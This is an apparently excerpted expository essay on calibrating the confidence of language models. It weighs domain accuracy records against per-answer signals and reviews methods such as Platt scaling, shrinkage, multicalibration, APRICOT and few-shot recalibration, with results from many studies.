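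Most of the literature concerns disagreement. Kelly (2006), in *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement*, considers two people who know the same evidence and are equally intelligent, careful and unbiased. He argues that once you have thoroughly examined the evidence, such a person's disagreement alone doesn't make it unreasonable to keep your view. Kelly (2010), in *Peer disagreement and higher‐order evidence*, objects to the rule that both should split the difference, because two people who had both misjudged the evidence could then make their beliefs reasonable by averaging them. His later view is that both the original evidence and what other people made of it count.

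Titelbaum, in *Rationality's Fixed Point*, goes further. He argues that a mistake about what rationality requires is always a failure of rationality, and he starts from a premise that most philosophers accept, namely that it is irrational to hold a belief while thinking that rationality forbids it. In outline:

1. Suppose the evidence requires Ann to believe the conclusion of a proof, but she thinks that rationality forbids her to believe it.
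2. If she believes the conclusion anyway, she violates the premise.
3. If she doesn't, she fails to believe what her evidence requires.
4. She is in trouble either way for as long as she keeps her mistaken opinion about rationality, so the fault lies in that opinion.

Titelbaum therefore concludes that when two equally able people disagree, whoever initially judged the evidence correctly should stand firm. Brian Weatherson similarly argues in his book *Normative Externalism* (2019) that what people should believe depends on their evidence, not on their opinion of their own rationality.

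Both the premises and the conclusion are still disputed. *It's OK to Make Mistakes* (2017) rejects Titelbaum's thesis, arguing that people can be reasonably mistaken about any subject, including rationality. In *More Hope for Conciliationism*, Justin defends the rule that equals who disagree should move their views toward each other. He argues that some of the problems critics find in this rule are general problems with evidence about one's own reliability.

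For language models, the right-reasons view supports judging each answer on its own less strongly than it first appears to. Kelly's argument is about disagreement between equals, and a 50% record is a stronger reason for doubt than an equal's disagreement. He grants that someone who knows she can't be objective about her own work has reason to defer to others, and that such weaknesses usually vary by domain. A poor record on drug interactions looks like such a case. The view is also hard to apply, because only those who reasoned correctly should stand firm, and a model that writes convincing bad proofs as readily as good ones can't tell whether it reasoned correctly.

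The argument for judging each answer on its own works when something other than the model checks the answer. A proof checker, a program that verifies each step mechanically, may accept the model's proof. Or a nurse may open the drug label that the model cited and find the same warning, word for word. She should then be very confident in the answer, whatever the model's record on drugs. Errors are still possible, since the proof checker can't confirm that the formal statement is what the user meant, and the label may be out of date. People who favor relying on the model's record can accept this and say that answers that pass such a check form their own domain, with accuracy close to 100%, but they still have to look at the individual answer to place it in that domain.

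### Records of an older model

A record of past accuracy describes the model that produced the answers and the questions it received, and both change. If an update raises a model's accuracy on drug interactions from 50% to 75% but the model still states 50% confidence, its Brier score includes an added penalty of 0.25² = 0.0625 per drug answer. This is larger than the example model's penalty for stating 70% everywhere.

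Updates to a model may also make its accuracy records go out of date faster in some domains than in others. Dawid describes a version of Karl who loses confidence whenever he fails an exam, so that each failure makes the next more likely. His lifetime failure rate is then a strange measure of his risk at the first attempt, because it includes the effects of failures that haven't happened yet. A developer who retrains a model on its mistakes hopes for the opposite, that each failure will make the next less likely. If the retraining works, the records go out of date fastest in the domains where the model was weakest.

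Users' questions also differ from the test questions developers mostly use to measure accuracy. Test questions tend to be complete, well formed and answerable, while a nurse may type half a sentence with two abbreviations in it. Akimitsu's economics problems, which contain irrelevant passages, show how much a small difference can matter.

The natural reply is to keep a running tally of the current model's last few hundred checked answers to real user questions, which would avoid most of these problems. It would require a lot of grading, and the count for any one domain would be small in the first weeks after each update. Defenders of the domain record can also object, I think strongly, that judging each answer on its own relies on past results too. If 80% of familiar-looking drug answers were right last spring, that figure describes last spring's model, just as the domain accuracy does. After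 an update or a change in what people ask, a familiar-looking answer may no longer be as likely to be right.

### Signals in a single answer

These arguments help the nurse only if there is some sign that a wrong answer is wrong. In 2022 Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* that large models could often judge whether their own answers were true, and that a model could be trained to predict, before answering, whether it could answer correctly. These predictions partly carried over to new kinds of task but were less well calibrated there. Those models are long out of use, and the more interesting question now is why the confidence that models state is so much less reliable than their internal signals.

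Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, studied the activations of three small models with downloadable weights, from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. Activations are the numbers a model computes as it reads text. Miao and Ungar had each model attempt each question 50 times and recorded the share it got right. They then fitted a *probe*, a weighted sum of the activations, to predict that share. For the Qwen model, the probe's predictions correlated with accuracy at 0.80, although nobody had asked the model about its confidence. A second probe predicted the confidence the model would state.

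If stated confidence drew on the accuracy signal, the two sets of weights should have pointed in similar directions. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite ones, stayed below 0.04 in every layer of the model. Two long lists of numbers can easily look unrelated by chance, so Miao and Ungar also compared sets of ten directions for each signal, and found them almost as far apart as random sets. The prompt also affected the similarity, which on a related measure reached +0.26 when the model only rated its confidence and fell to −0.63 when it had to rate its confidence and solve the problem in the same reply.

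They then forced the stated figure to follow the internal one. To find the direction that controls stated confidence, they put the same questions to the model with 11 different instructions, ranging from very cautious to very confident. They subtracted the average activations behind low ratings from those behind high ratings. Adding more or less of this difference while the model was writing moved its stated confidence up or down. On MATH, a set of competition problems, it took Llama's average from 18% to 86%. The full procedure works like this:

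1. The model reads the question, and the probe predicts from the activations how often it would answer correctly.
2. A curve fitted on other questions shows how hard to push to get that figure, on average, as the stated confidence.
3. The model states its confidence under that push, in a separate run from the one in which it solves the problem.

On MATH, this brought ECE down in all three models (the figures are percentage points):

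| Model | ECE, ordinary stated confidence | ECE after steering | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14.9 | 3.7 | 4.0 times |
| Mistral-7B | 35.1 | 3.3 | 10.6 times |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.0 | 10.7 | 3.4 times |

Miao and Ungar describe the improvement as four to seven times, which doesn't quite match these numbers. They conclude that stated confidence is poor because it fails to reflect information already present in the model. The result supports judging each answer on its own, since all the questions were mathematical and the probe still distinguished the harder ones from the easier ones.

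But the result also supports using past accuracy. The probe learned from 50 graded attempts at every training question, an unusually detailed track record. Its reading is also taken before the model answers. If a model solves a problem in 30 runs out of 50, the stated confidence should be about 60% in every run, including the 20 wrong ones. The reading is therefore a signal about the question, and a detailed enough tally of accuracy by mathematical topic and difficulty might capture some of the same information, but nobody compared the two. Miao and Ungar also acknowledge that larger models may behave differently.

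Most users can see a model's text but not its activations. In *Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories*, Boubnovski Martell, Stoisser and colleagues (2026) estimated confidence from the written reasoning of two commercial models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each model reasoned about a multiple-choice question four times without seeing the options. The researchers cut the reasoning into overlapping stretches of 30 words and used an embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers so that similar texts get similar lists. They measured how close the second-to-last stretch was to each option. The closest option became the answer, and the larger its lead over the other options, the higher the confidence.

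They avoided the last stretch because a model tends to state its answer there. On GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, the final words were closest to the answer the model was about to choose, whether or not it was correct.

This score reached an AUROC of 0.82 for Gemini and 0.75 for Claude on MedQA, a set of questions from American medical licensing exams, and 0.71 and 0.75 on GPQA. A model that gave its overall medical accuracy as its confidence on every MedQA question would score 0.5, so the score captures a lot of information about individual answers that a broad record misses. These figures are for the option that the distances picked, which may not be the answer the model would have given. But in a wider set of 18 tests, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues used the distances to rate the answer that most of the model's runs agreed on, and the distances still beat the level of agreement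 by a median of 0.06.

Their headline figure, a median AUROC of 0.78, is harder to use. It comes from combining the distance score with the model's stated confidence and a third signal, coverage. Agreement among eight runs got 0.71. To measure coverage, they had another model list possible answers and a judge model check whether the correct one was on the list. As described, coverage isn't available when a user needs it, because nobody has the correct answer to a real question in advance. It was also the strongest of the three signals in their open-ended tests, with a median of 0.73, compared with 0.67 for distance and 0.59 for stated confidence. Boubnovski Martell and colleagues say that coverage behaves like a prior for the question, meaning that it mostly reflects how hard the question is. Defenders of using past accuracy could reply that a track record also measures difficulty.

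The distance score also has a weakness. Both it and the agreement between runs gave higher confidence to errors where the right answer never came up in any run than to errors where the model considered the right answer and rejected it. The first kind of error is arguably worse. A model with no information about an interaction between two drugs may reason smoothly toward the wrong conclusion every time. A domain record would at least count such errors.

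Boubnovski Martell and colleagues also set up the signals on one collection of questions and tested them on another, which bears on the worry about ageing. The ranking of answers held up fairly well on the unfamiliar questions, with the median AUROC falling only from 0.70 to 0.66 for distance and from 0.63 to 0.62 for stated confidence. AUROC measures only that ranking, so finding out whether the figures were calibrated would still require checking fresh answers.

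## The case for combining the record with the case

On the combined view, a model should start from its past accuracy in the domain, then raise or lower its confidence based on evidence from the case at hand. Bayes' rule, the standard that Kahneman and Tversky applied to their participants, determines how large that adjustment should be.

### The odds calculation

The rule is simplest in odds, which are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false. A probability of 50% is odds of 1 to 1, and 90% is 9 to 1. The calculation has three steps:

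1. Turn the domain accuracy into odds.
2. Divide how common the signal is among right answers by how common it is among wrong ones. The result is the *likelihood ratio*.
3. Multiply the odds by this ratio and turn the product back into a probability.

In the drug example, 40 of the 50 right answers looked familiar, as did 10 of the 50 wrong ones. A familiar look was therefore four times as common among right answers as among wrong ones (80% against 20%). For an unfamiliar look, the ratio is one quarter (20% against 80%).

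| Domain and its accuracy | Starting odds | Familiar look (× 4) | Unfamiliar look (× ¼) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug interactions, 50% | 1 to 1 | 4 to 1, or 80% | 1 to 4, or 20% |
| History, 90% | 9 to 1 | 36 to 1, or 97% | 9 to 4, or 69% |

A familiar-looking answer warrants 80% confidence if it is about drugs and about 97% if it is about history. A familiar drug answer ranks above an unfamiliar history answer, which could never happen if confidence came from the record alone. If the ratio of 4 holds in history, the Brier score over all 200 answers falls from 0.125 to 0.117. The drop is small because the model gets few history questions wrong.

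But the calculation applies a ratio from drug questions to history, where familiarity may be less informative. Nearly every history question may look familiar to a model trained on a lot of history. If the question looked familiar for 90% of its right answers and 75% of its wrong ones, the ratio would be 1.2, and familiarity would raise confidence only from 90% to about 92%.

Signals do vary in this way between kinds of task. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision*, studied 14 open models that revise computer code. One of their signals was the lowest probability that a model gave to any token in its revision. The rank correlation between this signal and whether the revision improved the code (0 means no relation) ranged across models from 0.24 to 0.37 for ordinary bugs, but from 0.08 to 0.31 for security flaws.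 When the task was to act on a reviewer's comment, an average over all the tokens ranked the revisions better than the lowest probability did. Lin and colleagues suggest that a programmer can satisfy such comments in several ways, so a token may have a low probability only because there were other good choices.

### One curve for each domain

Multiplying by the record also counts it twice if the model's raw confidence already reflects the domain. Suppose the model is 97% confident in a familiar history answer, or 36 to 1, because training has left it surer of history than of drugs. Multiplying by the 9 to 1 record gives 324 to 1, or 99.7%. At those odds the model would get one such answer in 325 wrong, but it actually gets one in 37 wrong.

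Developers can avoid this double counting by fitting a curve to graded answers. For each domain d they look for the two numbers, a_d and b_d, that best fit the outcomes in this formula:

logit(p′) = a_d + b_d · logit(p)

Here p is the raw confidence, p′ is the corrected confidence, and the logit of a probability is the natural logarithm of its odds. The method is called Platt scaling, after John Platt, who published it in 1999. The first number shifts the confidence of every answer in the domain up or down, and the second stretches or shrinks the differences in confidence between answers. If raw confidence already reflects part of the record, the fit corrects only for the rest.

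The drug model gave 99% to familiar answers and 60% to unfamiliar ones. With a_d = −1.65 and b_d = 0.66, the curve turns these into 80% and 20%. The rival views are special cases of the same formula. When b_d is 0, every answer in the domain gets the same confidence, based on the record alone. When a_d is 0 and b_d is 1, the raw confidence is unchanged. Graded answers can therefore show how much weight to give the case signal in a given domain.

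As long as b_d is positive, the curve keeps the answers within a domain in the same order, so it can't improve discrimination there. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) confirms this for forecasts in three areas of biology. For each model and area, the researchers split the graded forecasts into two random halves, fitted a curve on each half and applied it to the other. Calibration error fell, but the ranking of the forecasts hardly changed.

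*Pinocchio* (2026) describes a program that estimates language models' confidence from the outside. The researchers left whole groups of domains out of its training, one group at a time, and its expected calibration error on the missing domains was 0.271. Platt curves fitted to about 100 graded answers from those domains reduced the error to 0.050. But the program also ranked answers less well in domains it hadn't trained on, and the curves didn't fix that.

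### Small samples

Rare kinds of questions seldom have as many as a hundred graded answers. If a model gets 14 of 20 right, the standard error of that 70% is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 20), or about 10 percentage points, so its true accuracy could plausibly be 20 points higher or lower. Halving that margin would take 80 answers.

*Shrinkage* reduces the damage by pulling each domain's figure toward the overall average, and pulling harder when the domain has few answers. If the model is right 70% of the time overall, and this average counts as 20 extra answers, the estimate is:

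(right answers in the domain + 20 × 0.7) / (answers in the domain + 20)

A domain with 4 right answers out of 5 gets an estimate of (4 + 14) / 25 = 72%, and one with 80 out of 100 gets (80 + 14) / 120, or about 78%. Both have a raw accuracy of 80%, but five answers are so little evidence that the first estimate stays close to the average.

The weight should depend on how much true accuracy varies between domains. A weight of 20 suits a model whose domain accuracies are typically about 10 points from the average. In the running example they are 20 points away, at 50% and 90%, so a weight of about 4 would fit better. Shrinkage also produces predictable errors, because it pulls estimates toward the average. If a model gets 1 of its first 5 answers right in an obscure domain, a weight of 20 gives (1 + 14) / 25 = 60%. If the true accuracy is 20%, users there will see confidence that is far too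 high until more grades come in. Shrinkage lowers the average error over many domains, but it tends to make confidence less accurate for users of the weakest ones.

Developers can shrink whole curves in the same way. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026) does this for the outside forecasts it compares language models with. It fits one Platt curve to all past questions and another to each class of question. It then gives the class curve's numbers a weight of n / (n + 50), where n is the count of past outcomes in the class, so the two curves count equally at 50 outcomes.

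*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) describes a system in which a language model searches the web and forecasts events, with questions from nine sources, such as prediction markets and economic databases. Murphy adjusts the forecasts with a Platt curve that has one slope for all sources and a separate shift for each, with a penalty that keeps the shifts small unless the data strongly support them. He scored forecasts on the Brier Index, a version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 100, with higher scores better. In preliminary tests on Kimi K2.5, a single Platt curve without the shifts raised the score by 0.72 points, and the version with shifts raised it by 0.98. When the model didn't see the crowd's forecast, the gains were 1.48 and 1.80. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, Murphy found no clear overall gain. He also tried pulling the average of five runs toward a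 prior estimate when the runs disagreed, but tuning set the pull to zero. The model had already seen the crowd's forecast in its prompt, so a further pull may have counted the same evidence twice.

With very few labels, a simpler curve may do better. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, tested language models as judges, which state how likely it is that another model's answer is right. The answers came from eight kinds of task, including arithmetic, summaries and computer code. They fitted curves to just 16 graded answers from the domain in question and tested them on 24 others, with these average results for eight small judges:

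| Curve fitted to 16 graded answers | Change in Brier score | Cases made worse |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling (one number) | −0.171 | 9% |
| Platt scaling (two numbers) | −0.136 | 12% |

*Temperature scaling* fixes a_d at 0 and fits only the stretch. This reduces the risk of fitting accidents in the sample, but it can only move confidence toward or away from 50%, so it couldn't turn the drug model's 60% into 20%. With somewhat more data, it becomes practical to fit a_d as well. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) plots calibration error on mathematics questions against the number of graded examples and shows a substantial improvement with just 50 examples.

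### When nobody has sorted the questions

A hospital that builds a drug tool knows its domain in advance, but a general assistant receives questions that nobody has sorted by domain. Some questions also belong to several domains at once, like the one in Portuguese about ibuprofen and warfarin. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues, 2024) addresses both problems.

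They formed groups in two ways. The first was clustering, in which a program used an embedding model to find clumps of similar questions. The second was *self-annotation*, in which a language model sorts the questions itself, for instance by saying whether one concerns mathematics or needs high-school knowledge. A question can be in several of these groups. They then corrected the confidence step by step:

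1. Among all the groups, and all the ranges of confidence within them, find the one where miscalibration does the most harm, taking its size into account.
2. Fit a two-number curve to the answers in that range and correct them.
3. Repeat until the Brier score stops improving on a separate set of graded answers, or until the worst remaining range contains too few answers.

The stopping rule matters because an older version of the method, which made a flat correction in each narrow band of confidence, overfitted badly. Detommaso and colleagues tested four models, now old, on six sets of questions, using 80% of each set for fitting and the rest for testing. On MMLU, the average Brier score (lower is better) was 0.3045 for the raw confidence, p(true), 0.2281 after fitting a single two-number curve to all questions, and 0.2254 after multicalibration with clusters. The older version scored 0.2517,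 so using groups without guarding against overfitting did worse than using no groups.

They also measured calibration separately in 16 MMLU topics, this time with self-annotated groups. The table gives the typical gap between confidence and accuracy in five of them, as the square root of the average squared gap:

| MMLU topic | Raw confidence | One curve for all | Multicalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
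| Mathematics | 40 points | 16 points | 15 points |
| Security | 39 points | 19 points | 15 points |
| Law | 36 points | 10 points | 9 points |
| Medicine | 25 points | 8 points | 8 points |
| History | 15 points | 16 points | 14 points |

Multicalibration beat the single curve in all 16 topics, but usually by little, probably because the raw scores erred in the same direction in most topics and one general correction removed most of the error. The nurse's model is harder to correct because its errors in history and drugs have opposite signs, so a single curve would leave both in place. There is a slight sign of this in the table, where the general correction made history slightly worse.

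*QA-Calibration of Language Model Confidence Scores* (Manggala, Mastakouri and colleagues, 2024) uses groups that don't overlap and requires calibration within each one, a standard it calls QA-calibration. To form the groups, a program turns each question and answer into a list of numbers, then repeatedly splits the collection, using one of the numbers for each split. The simpler of the paper's two methods divides each group into bins of similar confidence and replaces the confidence in each bin with the share of right answers there. The other method first fits a curve with a shift and slope shared by all groups, plus an adjustment to both for each group. It shrinks the adjustments for groups with little data, then fills the bins using the fitted values instead of the raw grades.

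They also prove a guarantee that holds however the data are distributed. To be confident that every bin is within 10 points of the truth, a developer needs about 300 graded answers per bin when there are 1,000 in total, and about 500 when there are 20,000. Twenty domains with three bins each would need roughly 30,000 graded answers, and few developers would collect that many again for every new model.

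In practice the methods helped with less. Manggala and colleagues used 60% of each dataset for fitting, and another language model graded the answers. For one version of the model Mistral on MMLU, the average gap within groups developed as follows:

| Correction to Mistral's stated confidence | Average gap within groups |
|---|---|
| None | 0.639 |
| One Platt curve for all questions | 0.258 |
| Separate bins in each group | 0.197 |
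| Shared curve, then bins in each group | 0.160 |
| Curve with shrunken group adjustments, then bins | 0.149 |

Groups make a much larger difference in the work of Manggala and colleagues than in that of Detommaso and colleagues, though most of the gain again comes from the first general curve. Part of the contrast between the studies comes from how they measured the results. Because the Brier score squares each gap, removing 5 points of miscalibration from every answer improves it by just 0.0025, about what multicalibration added on MMLU. Manggala and colleagues also measured calibration within the groups they had used for the correction, which favours their methods over a curve fitted without those groups. The group adjustments added little to a shared curve, and they added nothing for the model Gemma when its confidence was expressed in words.

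A newer method, which Lin and colleagues call *local Platt-scaling*, fits a Platt curve to each cluster. They compared it with fitting one curve for the whole task. They clustered code revisions by content and raw confidence, with at least 50 to 150 examples in each cluster so that every curve had enough data. The method adjusts a new revision's confidence with the curve from its nearest neighbour's cluster. If that neighbour is an outlier, the method uses the general curve or keeps the raw confidence.

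Local curves did better than a single curve. The improvement was clearest on reviewers' comments, where the single curve had left the most error, and less clear on bugs and security flaws. For the largest CodeLlama model, with the lowest token probability as the signal, expected calibration error after the single curve was 0.04 on bugs but 0.21 on comments. Lin and colleagues searched over cluster sizes and reported the settings that scored best on their calibration measures, which may make the local curves look somewhat better than they are.

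### Cluster accuracy as a training target

Once questions are in clusters, their accuracy can also train a program that reads the individual answer. Ulmer, Gubri and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Large Language Models Using Their Generations Only*, call their version APRICOT. It needs only the text that goes into and comes out of the model, and works like this:

1. The language model answers several thousand questions, and somebody marks each answer right or wrong.
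2. A clustering program groups similar questions, with as few as three in a cluster.
3. Each question gets its cluster's accuracy as a target. If the model got three of four similar questions right, all four have a target of 75%, including the one it got wrong.
4. A second, much smaller language model learns to predict the target from the question and the answer.

Ulmer and colleagues compared this with training the small model on whether each answer was right or wrong. They used 12,000 training questions from each of two collections, TriviaQA (trivia) and CoQA (questions about a passage of text), and two models, Vicuna 7B and GPT-3.5:

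| Model and questions | ECE, right-or-wrong targets | ECE, cluster targets | AUROC, right-or-wrong targets | AUROC, cluster targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, TriviaQA | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Vicuna, CoQA | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| GPT-3.5, TriviaQA | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| GPT-3.5, CoQA | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

Cluster targets gave better calibration every time and better discrimination on trivia. A single grade is a noisy sign of how often the model succeeds on that sort of question, and averaging over neighbouring questions removes some of the noise, much as shrinkage does. Part of the calibration gain probably comes from how Ulmer and colleagues trained the right-or-wrong version. They gave right and wrong answers equal total weight, which pushes predictions toward 50%. That would hurt calibration most for GPT-3.5 on TriviaQA, where 85% of the answers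 were right, but it can't explain much of the gain for Vicuna, which got 58% right.

When Ulmer and colleagues showed the small model only the question, its predictions were still respectable. Adding the answer improved them, and so did adding the answering model's written reasoning. This is fairly direct evidence for the combined view, since the kind of question provided much of the information and the individual answer added more.

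Cluster targets did not give the best result on every measure. On TriviaQA, GPT-3.5's stated percentages had an ECE of 0.01, better than APRICOT's 0.06, though their AUROC was worse, at 0.63 against 0.72. APRICOT also needs plenty of data and a good way to measure how similar questions are. *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing* (2024), Ulmer's thesis, recommends going back to right-or-wrong targets where these are lacking. It also warns that the small model may fail on questions unlike those it was trained on.

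### Domains with no graded answers

All the methods so far use graded answers from the domain, or from similar questions, to correct confidence. In *Few-Shot Recalibration of Language Models* (2024), Li, Khandelwal and Guu try to correct confidence for a new mix of questions without grading any of them. They first showed why a general curve isn't enough by measuring LLaMA-65B's calibration in each of MMLU's 57 subjects. In most subjects, ECE was higher than for all subjects together. In one combination of five subjects, ECE was 0.02 overall but 250% higher in virology, one of the five.

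Their remedy is a *recalibrator*, a smaller language model that reads 20 questions and predicts a correction curve:

1. Mix graded questions from different domains in random proportions, such as 80% biology and 20% history, to make 20,000 artificial "slices".
2. For each slice, work out the share of right answers above each level of confidence.
3. Train the recalibrator to predict those shares from 20 of the slice's questions, without their grades. Overestimates cost five times as much as underestimates in training, because they lead users to trust wrong answers.
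4. For a new slice, feed in 20 questions and convert the predicted shares into a correction curve.

The test slices were 2,000 new mixtures. Besides MMLU, Li and colleagues used XNLI, in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. It covers 10 genres in 15 languages, which they treated as 150 domains. Average ECE was as follows:

| Correction | LLaMA-65B, MMLU | PaLM 2, MMLU | PaLM 2, XNLI |
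|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.109 | 0.063 | 0.059 |
| One temperature for all domains | 0.099 | 0.063 | 0.057 |
| Temperature fitted to the 20 questions, with grades | 0.120 | 0.079 | 0.094 |
| Recalibrator, with the same 20 questions and no grades | 0.074 | 0.053 | 0.045 |
| The slice's true curve | 0.016 | 0.009 | 0.011 |

The recalibrator reduced expected calibration error (ECE) by 16% to 32% compared with no correction. The new slice has no record of its own, but the recalibrator identifies what the questions are about and applies what it learned from thousands of graded answers to similar ones. Its results are still far from the true curve.

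Temperatures fitted to 20 graded answers made PaLM 2's calibration worse, whereas 16 graded answers helped Afrin and Shihab's judges a great deal. The judges' raw expected calibration error was 0.393, or about 39 points, so even a rough correction was an improvement. PaLM 2 was only about 6 points off, and the sampling error from 20 answers was larger than the error the temperatures were meant to fix. As models become better calibrated, a useful domain correction will need more graded answers.

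The methods also differ in what somebody has to grade before they work:

| Method | Graded answers used for fitting | Needed for a new domain |
|---|---|---|
| One curve per domain | About 50 to 100 per domain | The same again |
| Multicalibration | 80% of each dataset | Enough to test whether the old groups still fit |
| QA-calibration | 60% of each dataset; 300 to 500 per bin for the guarantee | A new set, if the old groups don't cover it |
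| Local Platt-scaling | 1,615 to 1,917 per task, at least 50 per cluster | A new cluster's worth |
| APRICOT | 12,000 per dataset, plus 1,500 to choose settings | Probably new training data |
| Few-shot recalibration | Graded questions from many domains | None, but 20 ungraded questions |

The last row holds only if the new domain resembles the old ones. Most of Li and colleagues' test slices were new mixtures of domains the recalibrator had trained on. But they also held out ten XNLI domains completely, and measured how often each method found a confidence threshold there above which at least 90% of answers were right. The recalibrator found one for 74% of slices, compared with 63% for an average curve.

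Afrin and Shihab prove that no method can guarantee calibration in a new domain without grades or some assumption about how the domains are related. Suppose every question in two domains looks the same and gets the same raw confidence, but the model is right 25% of the time in one and 75% in the other. Any method must give both the same corrected figure, which will be at least 25 points off in one of them.

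In their experiments, applying a Platt curve fitted in one domain to another made the Brier score worse in 34% of cases, and in 55% for four newer judges. The newer judges had better raw confidence, so a bad correction could do more damage. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, a curve from another domain raised the Brier score by 0.052 on average, while a curve fitted to 16 graded answers from the right domain lowered it by the same amount and never made it worse.

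Similar accuracy in two domains may not make it safe to use one domain's curve in the other. Afrin and Shihab found that the difference in accuracy was a weak guide to whether a curve would transfer. The correlation was 0.25, which could be due to chance, and it fell to 0.09 when another model wrote the answers. Two domains can have the same accuracy even if high confidence signals right answers in one and wrong answers in the other. The study used only 40 questions per domain and only one leading commercial model, so the exact rates of harm are uncertain.

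## Whether models know their strong and weak domains

Developers could skip much of this grading if models could already predict where they go wrong. There is much better evidence that models can roughly estimate their overall accuracy than that they can identify the domains where they are more or less accurate than average.

### Confidence that moves too little

Suppose a model's stated confidence in a domain is 40% plus half its accuracy there. It states 85% confidence in history, where it is right 90% of the time, and 65% on drug interactions, where it is right 50% of the time. It ranks the two domains correctly, but it is 5 points underconfident in the strong one and 15 points overconfident in the weak one. This pattern, called the hard-easy effect, appears whenever confidence varies less across domains than accuracy does.

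The effect can arise without a bias, because someone who can't tell how hard a question is does best to keep their confidence near their usual success rate. The most extreme case is the model that was calibrated on average but stated 70% confidence on every history and drug question.

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) compared the stated confidence and accuracy of 11 models from 2024 and 2025, with a preregistered analysis plan. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on logic puzzles from the American law school admission test, where they got 58.6% right. On easier questions, in science trivia and reading comprehension, all but the smallest model were underconfident. The law school result is the least reliable, because the study kept only the 86 of 230 questions that every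 model had answered in a usable form.

Those tests differ in subject as well as difficulty, so Michael and colleagues wrote another, LifeEval, in which little changes except the difficulty. Each question gives a person's sex and minimum age, and the model guesses the age at death and states the chance that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. American life tables supply the true chance. With a margin of one year, the models stated an average chance of 34.2%, while the true figure was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, they stated 80.5%, while the true figure was 92.0%. The question includes the margin, so the models had the information to tell which version was harder.

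Michael and colleagues also measured how fast overconfidence grew with difficulty, and found that this varied between models. A slope of 0 means that confidence falls as fast as accuracy when questions get harder, and a slope near 1 means that it hardly falls. The six ordinary chat models averaged 0.73, with Claude Haiku 3 at 0.996. The five reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, averaged only 0.17, although their guesses were barely better.

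People show the effect too. Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, compared three older models with human results, using physics, chemistry and biology questions at high-school, college and expert level. The models' confidence responded less to difficulty than people's did, but it did respond to irrelevant instructions. A model stated higher confidence when told to answer as an expert than as a layman, though its accuracy was similar, so its confidence can't have been based on a count of past answers.

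*What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) reports a much larger gap for five small open models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question. The models' stated confidence averaged 60 to 78 points above their accuracy. Gemma 3 4B got 16% right but stated about 94% confidence. The models' token probabilities were 25 to 60 points lower than their stated confidence. On four easier tests, stated confidence was usually about as well calibrated as token probabilities, or better. The models have only 3 to 7 billion parameters and got just 16% to 29% of the MMLU-Pro questions right, so these results are weak evidence that leading commercial models have a gap of this size.

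Newer and larger models judge their confidence more accurately, but some are still overconfident and others underconfident. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) examined answers that models gave with at least 90% confidence. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence in these answers but was right about 82% of the time, while Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the evidence was easy to find. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question.

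Programming languages make convenient domains because their boundaries are clear. *Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025) describes tests of six models on multiple-choice questions about 37 languages. The models were most overconfident in languages where they did badly, typically rare ones such as COBOL, Prolog and Ceylon. In Python and JavaScript they were calibrated or underconfident. The paper's summary correlations are harder to use because several compare accuracy with the difference between two confidence measures rather than with overconfidence.

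### Asking a different question

Stated confidence may do badly partly because of how people ask for it. Xu and colleagues separated the confidence request from the answer. They showed a model ten questions and asked how many it could answer correctly, then asked for the answers in another prompt. Averaged over the nine combinations of subject and level, expected calibration error fell from 23 points to 13 for GPT-4o, from 33 to 14 for Claude 3 Sonnet, and from 27 to 14.5 for Llama 3 70B. (The paper's printed averages for GPT-4o and Claude are swapped; these come from the individual scores.)

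Most of the improvement came on hard questions, where the models had been far too confident. In high-school and college biology, where they got roughly 90% right, the new method made calibration worse in five of six cases. The method seems to have lowered confidence overall more than it taught the models where they were strong. Only GPT-4o's estimates became clearly more sensitive to difficulty.

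*Beyond Confidence* (Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 38 tasks from eight domains, with an easier and a harder set in each. After answering, each model rated its effort, understanding and ability from 1 to 10, along with its confidence. It also rated how pleasant the task was and how relevant it was to the model's goals and self-esteem.

The best single rating separated right from wrong answers better than confidence did:

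| Tasks | AUROC gain over confidence, commercial models | AUROC gain over confidence, open models |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.101 | 0.084 |
| Hard | 0.067 | 0.089 |

Effort or ability was usually the best rating, while the emotional ratings helped little. These gains are somewhat inflated because Bhattacharyya and colleagues picked the best rating for each model after seeing the results. But effort was the best rating often enough that a developer could reasonably have chosen it in advance. It also had the lowest calibration error and the highest resolution in Murphy's decomposition of the Brier score.

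Effort ratings were usually the best guide on tasks that need reasoning, while ratings of confidence or ability did better on tasks that mainly need recall. This makes sense, since a model may produce a wrong date with no more effort than a right one. Most of the nurse's drug questions are recall tasks. When Bhattacharyya and colleagues sorted the results by subject instead, they found no clear pattern in which rating was best.

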